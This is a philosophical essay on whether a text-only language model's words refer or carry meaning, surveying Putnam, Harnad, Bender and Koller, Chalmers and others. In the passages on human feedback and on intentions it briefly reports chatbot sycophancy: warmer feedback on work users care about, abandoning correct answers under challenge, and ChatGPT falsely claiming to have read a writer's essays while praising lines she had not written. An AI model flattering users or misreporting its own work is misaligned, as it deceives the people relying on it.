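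McDowell is troubled that we can replace books with electrical signals without changing how things strike the believer. What the interpreter says her beliefs are about then makes no difference from her point of view. The objects become, in his words, "merely noumenal so far as the subject is concerned", like Kant's things in themselves, which lie beyond all possible experience.

Olav Gjelsvik objected that Davidson would never have allowed the swap. For Davidson, how things strike someone is a matter of which beliefs she has, and those change with her surroundings. McDowell replied that he had meant the current state of her consciousness. Anyone who offers the supposed reassurance grants the sceptic that her consciousness could be the same in the vat, but denies that this threatens the truth of her beliefs. McDowell also regretted giving so much weight to a second-hand report of a spoken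 remark. His criticism of the reassurance seems fair, whether or not Davidson would have offered that reassurance.

It is quite plausible that some of a text-only model's words are about text. Sellars says that once a child can talk about language, her language-entry transitions include classifying speech or writing, as well as saying "this is a table". Similarly, if a user asks whether her message contains the word "apple", a model can answer yes because the word is there. So there is a case for saying that when the model writes "the word 'apple'", it refers to a word.

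The word "apple" without quotation marks is harder to read as referring to text. A model writes that apples grow on trees and that the word "apple" has five letters, but it doesn't normally write that apples have five letters. McDowell suggests in a footnote that one could still read "apple" as one pattern in text and "tree" as another without contradiction, but that reading would come entirely from the interpreter. The proposal also makes ordinary use of the model puzzling. A user who asks whether an apple is safe to eat after a week in the fridge wants to know about the fruit. If the answer is a truth about text, we still need to explain why she can rely on it when deciding whether to eat the apple.

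McDowell's complaint applies only partly to a text-only model. The brain in the vat is conscious, and the reassurance fails to connect how things seem to it with anything in particular. If the model has no experiences, that gap doesn't arise. But then nothing in the proposal shows that the model has beliefs about anything, even text.

### A dictionary with five words

Putnam's machine raises a question about reference, but the psychologist Stevan Harnad was more concerned with meaning and understanding. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asks how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". His example is someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each string of marks she looks up leads to more marks, and never to anything she understands. Harnad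 thinks an adult might just manage it by relying on her first language and her experience of the world, as people who decipher ancient languages do. But he thinks nobody could learn Chinese as a first language this way, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind faces this harder task.

A dictionary of five invented words is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the learner already understands "not", "or" and the other small words in the definitions, which makes her task easier.

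| Word | Definition | One reading | Another reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tam | not rol | hot | male |
| rol | not tam | cold | female |
| kest | sib or vun | water | horse |
| sib | kest that is rol | ice | mare |
| vun | kest that is tam | steam | stallion |

The learner sees only the first two columns. She can work out that every sib is a kest, that nothing is both sib and vun, and that any kest that isn't rol must be vun. She could pass a small exam. But if we pretend that all water is either ice or steam, both readings make every definition true. Even within the first reading, swapping hot with cold and ice with steam would keep every definition true.

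Suppose someone now gives her one link to the world outside the dictionary by teaching her to say "tam" whenever she touches something hot. This fixes the meaning of "tam" and also of "rol", which is whatever is not tam. It rules out the horses and the reversed reading. She also learns that vun is always hot.

However, "kest", "sib" and "vun" remain unconnected. She can't pick out vun without knowing what kest is, and the definition of kest is no use to her until she knows sib and vun. Kest might be water, iron or soup. Whatever stuff she chose, she could call the hot part of it vun and the rest sib, and all five definitions would be true. A second link, from "kest" to water, would settle what all three words mean.

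It also matters which word gets the first link. If she had learned to recognize only sib, she couldn't have worked out what any of the other four words refers to.

Harnad uses "zebra" as an example of a word that needs no link of its own. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes, and who knows that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra the first time she saw one. Harnad says that "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". For those words he proposes two kinds of internal state: copies of what reaches the senses, which let a person tell one horse from another, and detectors for the features that separate horses from everything else. Neither kind means anything by itself. Harnad says that a system that could only name what it saw, much like the sorting machine, would have "an inert taxonomy" until it could combine the names into sentences.

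Those who modelled the mind as a symbol system usually answered that one need only connect the symbols to the world "in the right way". Harnad replied that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition. John Searle had already objected that a camera would only give a program more symbols. Harnad also admits that his own proposal may not be enough, because even a system that could identify and describe everything its symbols refer to might not have captured "subjective meaning".

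A language model is a neural network and doesn't follow explicit rules for combining symbols, so it is not a symbol system in Harnad's strict sense. Harnad himself proposed using neural networks to learn which features go with which names. But the networks he had in mind received names together with sensory input, and his worry still applies to a text-only model because it receives only the names.

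A real language has far more words than this dictionary, and far more relations among them, which should rule out most of the rival readings. In the second chapter of *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam argues that this could never rule out all of them. One can reinterpret "cat" and "mat" to refer to cherries and trees, adjust the other words to match, and keep every true sentence true. He meant this as a difficulty for a certain view of human reference too, so it counts against machines only if people can fix what their words refer to in some way that machines can't. Even if only one reading survived, finding it would take someone who knew both the words and the world, so the learner still couldn't point to a kest.

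### Programmers and writers

Putnam noticed that his machine differs from the ant. The ant could have left the same trail if Churchill had never lived, but the programmers would hardly have written the same program in a world without apples. They had seen apples, so apples have some causal connection to the machine's output. Putnam considers this connection too weak for the machine's words to refer to apples. By a fantastic coincidence, the same machine could have existed in a world that never had apples. More importantly, its output would not change if apples ceased to exist.

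The first reason seems to rule out human reference too. By an equally fantastic coincidence, a brain just like Anna's could have existed in a world without apples, and nobody concludes that Anna's word "apple" doesn't refer. The second reason is better, but people also refer to things whose disappearance they haven't noticed. Anna can talk about a friend who died an hour ago, even if she hasn't heard the news. Putnam could answer that Anna met her friend, and that losing contact with something is different from never having had it.

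A language model got its words quite differently from Putnam's machine or Harnad's dictionary. Putnam's programmers worked out by hand what the machine would say, whereas a language model's developers adjusted its numbers using billions of sentences written by people who do perceive. Some of those people were looking at an apple as they wrote, had just bitten into one, or were correcting a friend who had mistaken a quince for one. Unlike a dictionary of definitions, the training text therefore preserves traces of a great many language-entry transitions. The model also depends on what apples are like in much finer detail than Putnam's machine does. If apples had been blue or had tasted of salt, people would have written different things and the model would have turned out differently.

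After training, the model is as insensitive as Putnam's machine to what later happens to apples, unless users tell it or developers retrain it on newer text. Its connection to apples is detailed but second-hand, and whether that connection is "appropriate" remains open. Putnam can't dismiss it merely for being second-hand, since he argued elsewhere that he could refer to elms without being able to tell them from beeches, as long as other speakers could.

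## The octopus on the cable, and whether reference can be inherited

The best-known argument that second-hand contact with the world is not enough for understanding involves an octopus. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate uninhabited islands. Earlier visitors left telegraphs connected by an underwater cable, which A and B use to send each other messages.

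A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, finds and taps the cable. O knows no English and can't observe either island, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns. Over time it learns to predict how B will answer whatever A types. It also notices that some words appear in similar contexts, so one can often replace another. But if someone put a coconut and a nail in front of O, it couldn't tell which was the coconut.

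Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A itself, pretending to be B. A has no reason to be suspicious, which makes this an easy version of Turing's test. At first O succeeds, because most of the islanders' messages are small talk and any reply that fits the conversation will do.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult. She sends detailed instructions for building one and asks B how he got on. O can't follow the instructions, because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about ropes and nails, so O sends that. A may well be satisfied with this answer, but Bender and Koller say all of its meaning comes from her.

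Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. To help her, O would have to connect her words with real sticks and a real bear, and it can't. Bender and Koller write that O would fail the test here, except that the bear eats A before she notices the deception.

### What Bender and Koller claim

Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, even in principle. They define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. Each pair (e, i) in M joins an expression e to an intent i that people can use e to evoke. To understand e is to get from e to i. A second relation, C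 ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its standing meaning s, which stays the same on every occasion of use.

Suppose Anna texts Ben "the kettle's boiling". The standing meaning is about the kettle, and is true or false depending on whether the kettle is boiling. Anna's intent may be to get Ben to come and make the tea. Ben gets the standing meaning from his knowledge of English and guesses the intent from what he knows about Anna. Bender and Koller claim that a system can't learn from text alone how expressions relate to either standing meanings or intents, because text contains only the expressions.

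They also give an example that doesn't involve guessing at intents. They treat the meaning of a Java program as a function from inputs to outputs, and imagine a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. But real code rarely comes without such samples, because programmers write comments and tests that state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Similarly, people write down what they meant by a remark, what happened next and what coconuts look like. All of this is still form, but it carries a good deal of information about what form relates to. That weakens the claim that form contains too little information, though O still hasn't encountered a coconut.

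Bender and Koller also used the story to predict that O's use of language would eventually diverge from a person's, and this prediction has held up poorly. In December 2019, they told GPT-2, an early language model, that a bear was chasing them and asked what to do with some sticks. It replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that leading models now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests. These tests don't refute Bender and Koller, who said only that the divergence would come eventually. But arguments that rely on failures like GPT-2's are no longer safe.

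Researchers have long been split on the question. When Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing in 2022, about half thought a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since the respondents answered before ChatGPT came out.

Bender and Koller define meaning through what speakers intend, so their argument is mostly about understanding. Whether the word "coconut" in one of O's messages refers to coconuts is a separate question.

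### Borrowed names

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) take up the question about reference in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* with the example of Luke, a logic student. Luke first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a single sentence, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke then texts a friend that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

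Luke has said something false about Peano, but the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If Luke's beliefs determined who he referred to by "Peano", he would have said something true about Gödel. He refers to Peano because he got the name from someone who got it from someone else, in a chain that leads back to Peano.

This account comes from Saul Kripke and Putnam. Philosophers call it externalist because, on this account, facts outside a speaker's head help determine what her words refer to. It applies to kinds of stuff as well as to people. Most people who talk about uranium have never seen any and couldn't tell it from another grey metal. They still refer to uranium, partly because of the word's history and partly through deference, which means using a word with the meaning it has for a community or its experts without fully mastering it. Putnam's elms and beeches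 work the same way.

Putnam's "Twin Earth" thought experiment shows that what a word refers to can depend on its history. He imagines a planet just like ours, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets believed the same things about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because each group had been using it to talk about the liquid on its own planet.

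If this is right, a language model's training text is more than a collection of shapes. When the name "Peano" appears in it, it usually comes from people whose use of the name leads back to Peano, whether or not the model has any access to that history. O got "coconut" from two people who were surrounded by coconuts, but no such chain lay behind the trail of Putnam's ant.

For Mandelkern and Linzen, the important question is then whether a model belongs to a community of speakers who use the word in this way. They see some reason to think it does, since it talks with people in fairly ordinary ways, but they don't claim to have settled the matter. Belonging may also require being ready to infer that an elm is a tree. This is not a great obstacle, because language models are best at connections between words.

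Intentions are more of a problem, because a speaker may have to intend her word to refer to whatever it refers to in her community. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that this intention can't involve explicit thoughts about reference, since young children refer to things without having such thoughts. They leave open whether a model could have the intention implicitly.

They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably agree that when Izzy writes "Peano", he refers to Peano. The example suggests that a speaker can borrow almost all his words without having encountered the things they stand for. But Izzy is human and presumably wants to get out. It is less clear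 that something with no wants or intentions could borrow words as he does.

According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), even if a model's words refer, their reference is derivative, because it still comes from people's dealings with things.

### What a system is for

Patrick Butlin argued in 2021, as Mandelkern and Linzen mention, that externalism supports the view that chatbots could share the concepts our words express, but not the view that pure language models could. Sharing those concepts takes more than producing words that refer.

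On Butlin's view, a state represents something only if it has the function of carrying information about that thing, and the functions of a system's parts depend on what the whole system is for. GPT-3, the model he had in mind, was trained only to continue text. That task requires information about which words tend to follow which, so GPT-3 may represent the word "skin", but it doesn't need to represent skin itself. GPT-3 correctly answered about 64 per cent of the questions in one trivia test, but Butlin thinks this is because likely sentences are often true. Using GPT-3 to find things out doesn't make that its function, just as using a kettle as a doorstop doesn't make holding doors open part of what it was designed to do.

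A medical chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and recommends what to do works well only if its advice suits the patient. So it would probably need a state whose function is to record, for example, that a patient has a red patch of skin on her calf. If it could also recombine the elements of such states, and represent a red ankle and a swollen calf as easily as a swollen ankle and a red calf, the states would have the kind of structure that concepts have.

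The chatbot has never seen red or had a rash. Butlin treats this as incomplete understanding, which externalists already allow for. In Tyler Burge's well-known example, a man believes he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints, but his belief is still about arthritis. The chatbot's case is more extreme, because it has no experience of anything its words describe, whereas Burge's man has joints, knows what pain is like and is missing one fact about a disease. Butlin accepts that the chatbot's conception of a headache would be radically different from ours, but he thinks it could have the same concept.

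Few of today's models fit Butlin's description of GPT-3. Millière and Buckner point out that the later stages of training give a model functions beyond predicting the next token. They call it a fallacy to infer from the original training objective that a model only predicts tokens. By Butlin's standard, then, a modern text-only assistant falls somewhere between GPT-3 and the medical chatbot, depending on what its later training rewards.

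### Can human feedback connect a model to the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think that this further training can be enough. The problem that Harnad's dictionary raised for symbols arises again for the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a language model works with. They complain that people use the word "grounding" for five different things, which, in the case of the word "kettle", are roughly these:

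- Referential grounding connects the system's states with actual kettles.
- Sensorimotor grounding links the word to perception and action, such as the sound of boiling water or the act of pouring.
- Relational grounding links the word to other words, as a dictionary does.
- Communicative grounding is what two speakers do when they make sure that they mean the same kettle.
- Epistemic grounding ties what a system produces to a reliable source of facts, such as the manufacturer's manual.

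Only referential grounding bears directly on whether the model's states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a system can have it without a camera or a body, and that neither guarantees it. They say they make no claim about whether models understand language or know what they mean.

The first step of the argument is about causal history. Kettles affect the model through what people write, so the model's states can carry information about kettles. But tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and few people would say they represent it, since nothing would count as the rings getting the age wrong. The second step is therefore about function. A state represents something, and can misrepresent it, if the state is there because it carries information about that thing. Similarly, a heart is for pumping blood because pumping blood kept animals with hearts alive.

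Reinforcement learning from human feedback is supposed to supply the function. The language model produces several answers to a question, and people rank them. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings, and adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Suppose the model is asked for the boiling point of water at sea level, and it gives 100 degrees Celsius in one answer and 80 in another. The raters prefer the first because it is true, and the training strengthens whatever states in the model led to it. The strength of those states then depends partly on how water behaves, and not only on what people tend to write.

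This meets Butlin's objection on his own terms, but it depends heavily on the link between what raters prefer and what is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, describe training on human feedback as further training in token prediction. That isn't a very good objection, because training at this stage scores answers the model has produced itself instead of comparing its predictions with an existing text. Millière and Buckner's warning about the original objective applies here too.

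Stone and Stojnić (2026) raise a more serious problem in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. Reward models capture the combined preferences of many raters, who may like an answer for different reasons. The paper cites research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that many chatbots give warmer feedback on work the user cares about and often retreat from correct answers when challenged. Stone and Stojnić use this to question whether chatbots intend to communicate. The problem also bears on function, because training may have strengthened states that help to please people, whether or not those states carry information about water.

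Still, selection doesn't have to be perfect to produce a function. A frog will snap at a small pellet as well as a fly, but its visual system has the function of helping it catch flies, because catching flies kept its ancestors fed. Raters know at what temperature water boils, and they probably reward true answers about such familiar facts often enough. On obscure subjects they can't tell whether an answer is true, so a confident falsehood may score as well as the truth. It is also hard to show that any particular state of the model has a function concerning water, since a single score for a whole answer slightly changes a vast number of parameters. The argument makes referential grounding plausible for familiar facts but leaves it unproven for most others.

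### Do words need intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think no causal history could make a model's output meaningful, because words have meaning only if the right intentions lie behind them. They accept much of externalism but deny that it removes the need for intentions.

Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in the window for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they think she means the cricket bat. Most people would still say that she said something false. What she meant by "bat" seems to have settled what she said, even though her sentence would be true if "bat" were read as "cricket bat". Similarly, "Malik is quite tall" may be true of a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall if the speaker means tall for his age.

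Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words. The same marks could belong to any number of possible languages, so something has to connect them with the conventions of English. They think only the speaker's beliefs and intentions can do this, though these can be implicit. Sita only needs to have a concept of the animal that leads her to say "bat".

They use Kripke to argue that deference can't take the place of intentions. Kripke said that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she doesn't have that intention. A chain of speakers therefore passes on reference only if the speakers intend to defer. If a model has no intentions, it can't defer to anyone, and the chain stops at the training text.

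Their reasons for thinking that models lack even implicit intentions vary in strength. They point out that tokens often aren't meaningful units, and that the same kind of network can also learn from protein data, so nothing in its design marks its input as language. They also claim that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the writer had in mind, but this is true only of the vector the model starts with. Millière and Buckner explain that each layer of the network updates a token's vector based on the tokens around it. Stone and Stojnić describe how training separates the two meanings of "racket", because one helps to predict words like "tennis" and the other words like "din". This may fall well short of an intention, but it means that a model can treat two words with the same spelling as different words.

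If the outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers give them an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. Someone who asks about flying mammals and gets an answer that mentions "bats" will assume the word refers to the animal, and may learn something true. This is close to Bender and Koller's account of A, who makes sense of messages that have no meaning of their own.

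Stone and Stojnić present the whole dispute as a choice among three claims that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots produce is meaningful.
2. It is meaningful only if the chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third and hold that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić reject the second and argue that it is false even of people.

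Their main evidence is slips of the tongue. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats". She has said something false and loses the point, even though she never intended to use the word "rats". Or suppose a doctor means to send his child the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends it to a nurse. If the nurse tests a patient at four, it would be bizarre to tell her that the message had no meaning.

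According to Stone and Stojnić, which word someone has used depends on how she came to produce it. In producing it, she selects an entry from her mental vocabulary whose history leads back to whoever coined the word. This gives the right answer about Sita too, since her entry for the animal produced her word. They say that the aardvark's owner has coined a new name that happens to be spelled like the old one. A language model also selects items it has acquired from people's use of them, so they conclude that it produces real words with their ordinary meanings. They compare it to a chess program, whose moves are moves in chess even though it doesn't intend to follow the rules.

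They hold that even pronouns depend on rules more than on intentions. In the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her," people tend to hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even if the speaker makes clear that she meant Thatcher. If the speaker's intention settled the reference, the sentence should sound fine.

The slips prove less than Stone and Stojnić suggest. The quiz contestant still intends to speak English and to answer a question, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that this general intention is what connects her words with English. If so, the slips show that a word can have a meaning without a specific intention behind it, but not that a system with no intentions can produce meaningful words.

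But Stone and Stojnić explain the cases better as a group. The way a word is selected and the history behind it seem to account for Sita, the contestant and the aardvark, so a separate intention adds little to the explanation. Their view also makes it easier to criticize chatbots. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading her essays, it replied that it was reading every word, and it praised lines she hadn't written. We would naturally call its claims false. On the other view they were meaningless, and false only within a pretence that Guinzburg supplied, which is possible but rather roundabout.

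Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, reaches a similar conclusion by separating the conditions for meaningful words from the conditions for thoughts. Words get their meaning partly from an existing language, and thoughts don't depend on a language in the same way. So a model could fail every reasonable test for having thoughts and still produce meaningful sentences.

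### What inherited reference secures

If this is right, "coconut" in O's messages refers to coconuts, and the messages can be true or false. Bender and Koller could still be right that O doesn't understand any of them. Stone and Stojnić themselves call meaning "a low bar" and say it doesn't imply a mind. Mandelkern and Linzen also distinguish what a model's words refer to from whether the model refers to anything.

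O and the tourist with the Hungarian phrasebook are in the same position. Luke is in a better one because he knows what a person is and roughly what a proof is. He can wonder whether the claim about Peano is right, look it up, and take it back if it's wrong. These abilities let him think about Peano as well as use his name, and he didn't get them from the chain of speakers who passed him the name.

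If the argument from human feedback works, it would establish somewhat more than reference. It would show that some of the model's states have content, so that the model could represent water as boiling at 100 degrees and not just produce the sentence. But McDowell also requires that a thinker's state be a reason for what she goes on to judge. The raters in the example know something about water, which gives them a reason to prefer one answer to the other, but the model receives only a change to its weights.

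Suppose O sends A the message "there's a bear behind you", and by luck there is one. The word "bear" refers to bears and the message is true, but the bear hasn't affected O, and O has no reason to think it is there. McDowell thinks people can learn facts by being told them, without seeing them for themselves, as long as they understand what they are told. A can learn about the bear from O's message if she has reason to trust it, but inherited reference alone doesn't enable O to learn anything from A's messages.

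## The floating man and the thinker with no senses

The octopus receives many messages, and the dispute is over whether it understands any of them. Philosophers have also imagined the opposite case, a being that clearly thinks but receives nothing through the senses. If such a being is possible, thought itself doesn't require sensory input, and we would then need to know what the being's thoughts could be about.

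### Avicenna's floating man

The most famous example comes from a work on the soul that the Persian philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina) wrote around 1027. He asks the reader to imagine being a man who has just come into existence, all at once and fully formed, and can't see anything outside himself. The man hovers in air or in a void, feels no movement of air, and has his limbs spread so that they don't touch. A second version, in Avicenna's *Selections on the Floating Man*, adds that he hears no sound. Avicenna thinks this man would have no doubt that he exists, though he would not affirm that he has a hand, a heart or a brain, or any length, width or depth.

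According to Adamson and Benevich (2018), in *The Thought Experimental Method*, Avicenna was dissatisfied with Aristotle's definition of the soul as the perfection of a living body, because it describes how the soul relates to a body but not what the soul is in itself. The floating man was meant to show that having a body is not part of the soul's essence, just as having three equal sides is not part of what it is to be a triangle. Alwishah, in *Ibn Sina on Floating Man Arguments*, finds that Avicenna first tried to show that the self could exist without the body, and in a later version that one could form a concept of the self that left the body out.

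Many readers have thought the argument commits a fallacy. Someone can be certain that Cicero existed and have no opinion about Tully, even though Cicero was Tully. In the same way, the man could be certain that his soul exists and know nothing of his body, even if his soul were his body. Adamson and Benevich answer that Avicenna believed anyone who grasps an essence grasps everything that belongs to it, which they admit is controversial.

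We can set this objection aside if we only want to know whether the man thinks. For that we need Avicenna's premise that the man would be aware of himself. Avicenna doesn't argue for this premise in this passage, but expects a perceptive reader to agree with it.

But the floating man still has working eyes, and he could feel his limbs if they touched. He may also feel his heartbeat or picture things. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at New York University, points out in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023) that the case therefore shows at most that someone can think without using his senses. Chalmers wants to know whether a thinker needs to have senses at all.

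### The sense-thought thesis

Chalmers argues against what he calls the sense-thought thesis, which holds that nothing could think at a given moment unless it had the capacity to sense then or earlier. He counts wondering, believing and desiring as thinking, but takes judging as the central case.

The thesis covers every possible thinker. Chalmers notes that Aristotle and Aquinas accepted it for humans but not in general, because they held that God and angels could think without senses. The words "having had" allow for a woman who loses all her senses at forty and goes on thinking. Chalmers also considers a case from Peter Unger in which an exact duplicate of her suddenly comes into existence and has never been able to sense anything. The thesis implies that the duplicate does not think. Anyone who believes that it does may prefer a version on which thinking requires present senses or something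 like them, such as visual imagery. Chalmers rejects that version too.

He distinguishes three elements in the idea of sensing. The first is input from the outside world. The second is experience, the rich conscious quality of seeing or hearing. The third is analog representation, in which a state represents things more like a picture than like a word. Ordinary seeing has all three, but other cases can lack one. Imagery needs no input, unconscious perception involves no experience, and a digital sensor needs no analog representation.

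Chalmers counts a system as sensing if it has any one of these. This makes his task harder, because a counterexample to the thesis must lack all three. He calls such a being a pure thinker. It can think, but it has never been able to sense anything, even its own body, and it has no imagery. His decision not to count introspection as a sense, at least to begin with, is important to the argument.

### Is a pure thinker possible?

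Chalmers knows of no human pure thinker. People sometimes mention Helen Keller, but she could touch, smell and taste, and she wasn't born deaf or blind. A human born without any working senses would very likely never learn to think. So he turns to machines, and imagines a sealed system with no inputs or outputs that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. His argument then runs:

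1. A pure thinker is conceivable, at least at first sight.
2. Whatever is conceivable at first sight is possible, unless there is a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt either that we have really conceived of it or that its being conceivable shows it to be possible.
3. There is no defeater here.
4. So a pure thinker is possible, and the sense-thought thesis is false.

Chalmers worries most about the kind of defeater that involves a hidden essence. People could once imagine water with no hydrogen in it, but chemists found that water is H₂O, so what people had imagined wasn't water. Perhaps thinking will also turn out to be an underlying state that requires sensing. Then the sealed system would only be doing something similar, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that our concept of thinking isn't so closely tied to how humans do it. Even if it were, a machine that schminked would be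 on a par with a person who thinks.

He then looks at five theories that might be defeaters. Each has a weak version about some thoughts and a strong version about all thoughts. Only a strong version would rule out pure thinkers.

Concept empiricists hold that concepts consist partly of sensory experience or sensory representation. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz defend the view for all human concepts, including numbers. Chalmers answers that the evidence on abstract subjects such as mathematics favours representations not tied to any particular sense. He adds that even Barsalou allows that an AI system might have such concepts.

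Externalists hold that thoughts depend partly on the thinker's surroundings. Twin Earth supports this for "water". Burge's arthritis example suggests that the same can be true of any concept, even "two", since someone may rely on other people for what the word means. But the example doesn't show that everyone who thinks about the number two must rely on other people or on anything else outside themselves.

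The remaining theories concern tools, the body and movement. Chalmers and Andy Clark argued in 1998 that a person's thinking can extend into a notebook. Their argument compares the notebook with ordinary memory, so it assumes that some thinking needs no notebook. Other theories hold that all thinking involves the body or bodily action, but Chalmers cites recent reviews that favour weaker versions. Proving a theorem may require mental action, but it's hard to see why it should require being able to move a limb.

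Chalmers acknowledges that these arguments are quick and inconclusive. His first premise also assumes more than it seems to. We can easily picture a sealed computer going through states that an engineer could read as a proof about primes. It is harder to say what we add to that picture when we suppose that the computer *judges* that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers can add consciousness, because he takes pure thinkers to be conscious. But a reader who doubts that a sealed computer could judge anything would have to grant the point at issue to accept the premise.

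McDowell argues that a thinker can have thoughts about the world only if the world can give her reasons. His argument isn't among the five, and he doesn't say that concepts consist of sensory material or that every thought extends beyond the head. Chalmers allows that a defeater might come from "complex a priori reasoning" instead of from science, and McDowell's argument would be a defeater of that kind if it works.

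### What it could think, and what language adds

If pure thinkers are possible, Chalmers thinks one could think "I think, therefore I am" and have concepts such as object, part, cause, law and truth. It's hard to construct a Twin Earth case for these concepts. Two thinkers who are alike inside may mean different liquids by "water", but they could hardly mean different things by "and". Using such concepts, a pure thinker could also think about what lies outside it. It could think that another thinker exists, that something causes its thoughts, or that there are three quantities related by certain laws.

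If a thinker with no senses can introspect, it can do better than guess. It could notice patterns in its own thoughts and look for the best explanation of them. Chalmers suggests that it might build a small empirical science this way.

A pure thinker's other concepts would be thin or missing. It could know at most where red stands in a mathematical system of colours, rather like Mary, the imaginary scientist who studies colour from inside a black-and-white room. It could not fully grasp what walking is, and it could not use "that one" to pick out something in view. It could not think of Barack Obama by name, since it has no connection with him, though it might be able to think of "the person with such-and-such characteristics". Chalmers is unsure about space, but he suspects that part of our ordinary concept of it comes from perceiving things laid out around us, which would leave the pure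 thinker with only the mathematics. It might get an idea of time by noticing one thought follow another. Chalmers calls pure thinkers "structuralist" thinkers, at least about anything that isn't mental.

Chalmers then adds language by imagining a "pure thinker/talker" that understands and produces sentences but doesn't see or hear them. It receives them through some digital channel, as a language model does. On his broad definition, this channel already counts as a sense because it provides input, so the thinker/talker can't be a counterexample to the sense-thought thesis as he first stated it. He uses it instead to argue that a thinker can understand language with no senses beyond the one that delivers the words.

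| Thought or concept | Pure thinker | Pure thinker/talker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two plus two is four | Available | Available |
| I think | Available | Available |
| Something causes my thoughts | Available | Available |
| Obama, water | Only by description | Available, by picking up the word |
| "That person" | Not available | Only by relying on a speaker who can see the person |
| Red, loud, painful | Structure at most | Partial, through structure and deference |
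| Walking, dancing | Structure at most | Partial |
| Space | Mathematical only | Arguably still partial |

The largest gain is in names and words for kinds. After enough sentences about Obama, the thinker/talker can think about him, because his name connects it to him through other speakers. Luke inherits reference to Peano in the same way, but Chalmers holds that the thinker/talker gains thoughts about Obama as well as a word for him. The thinker/talker can borrow a "that" in a similar way. If a user looking at someone writes "that person is hungry", the thinker/talker can agree that that person is hungry, and its "that person" refers to whoever the user meant.

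Chalmers claims to have answered one argument that language models don't think, namely that thought requires senses and they have none. He doesn't claim that language models think, or that they are thinker/talkers.

### Arithmetic, and the thought "I think"

The argument built from McDowell's premises concerns only thought about the world that we learn about through experience. If a machine that did nothing but prove theorems about primes had all the thoughts Chalmers attributes to it, that would not contradict McDowell.

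Kant was stricter, holding that we can't work out that seven plus five is twelve from the concepts alone and need something to count, such as fingers or dots. He wanted to explain what makes arithmetic true of anything, and Chalmers's evidence doesn't quite address that question. Psychologists may find that the brain stores numbers in a form that belongs to no particular sense, but this wouldn't answer it. Few philosophers of mathematics now accept Kant's view of arithmetic, though, and McDowell's argument doesn't depend on it.

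The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson had an argument against allowing a thinker with no senses the thought "I think", which may look as safe as arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, he held that a thinker can't credit herself with experiences unless she is ready to credit others with them too. To do that she has to be able to pick others out, and Strawson thought that nobody could pick out a subject that wasn't in space. He was arguing against Descartes, who took "I" to stand for something distinct from the body, but the argument also applies to the sealed machine, because it can think that some other thinker exists but can't single one out.

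Strawson seems to ask for too much here. It's reasonable to say that I don't understand "thinks" if I can't see how it could be true of anyone else. But the machine can see that, since it can suppose that there are other thinkers. Strawson needs a further reason why it should also be able to find another thinker.

### Strawson and Evans on things and places

Strawson has a stronger case about thoughts of particular things. In *Individuals* (1959) he asks what makes a thought about one object and no other. Sometimes the thinker perceives the object. Otherwise she has to describe it, and something else in the universe might fit the same description. Anna may think of a kettle with a dented lid on a white stove, but there could be a kitchen just like that one on a distant planet. She can rule out the duplicate by relating the kettle to something she perceives, as when she thinks of the kettle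 in the house across the road from *this* one. Strawson concludes that we pick out particular things by their places in a single system of space and time, which each of us centres on her own surroundings.

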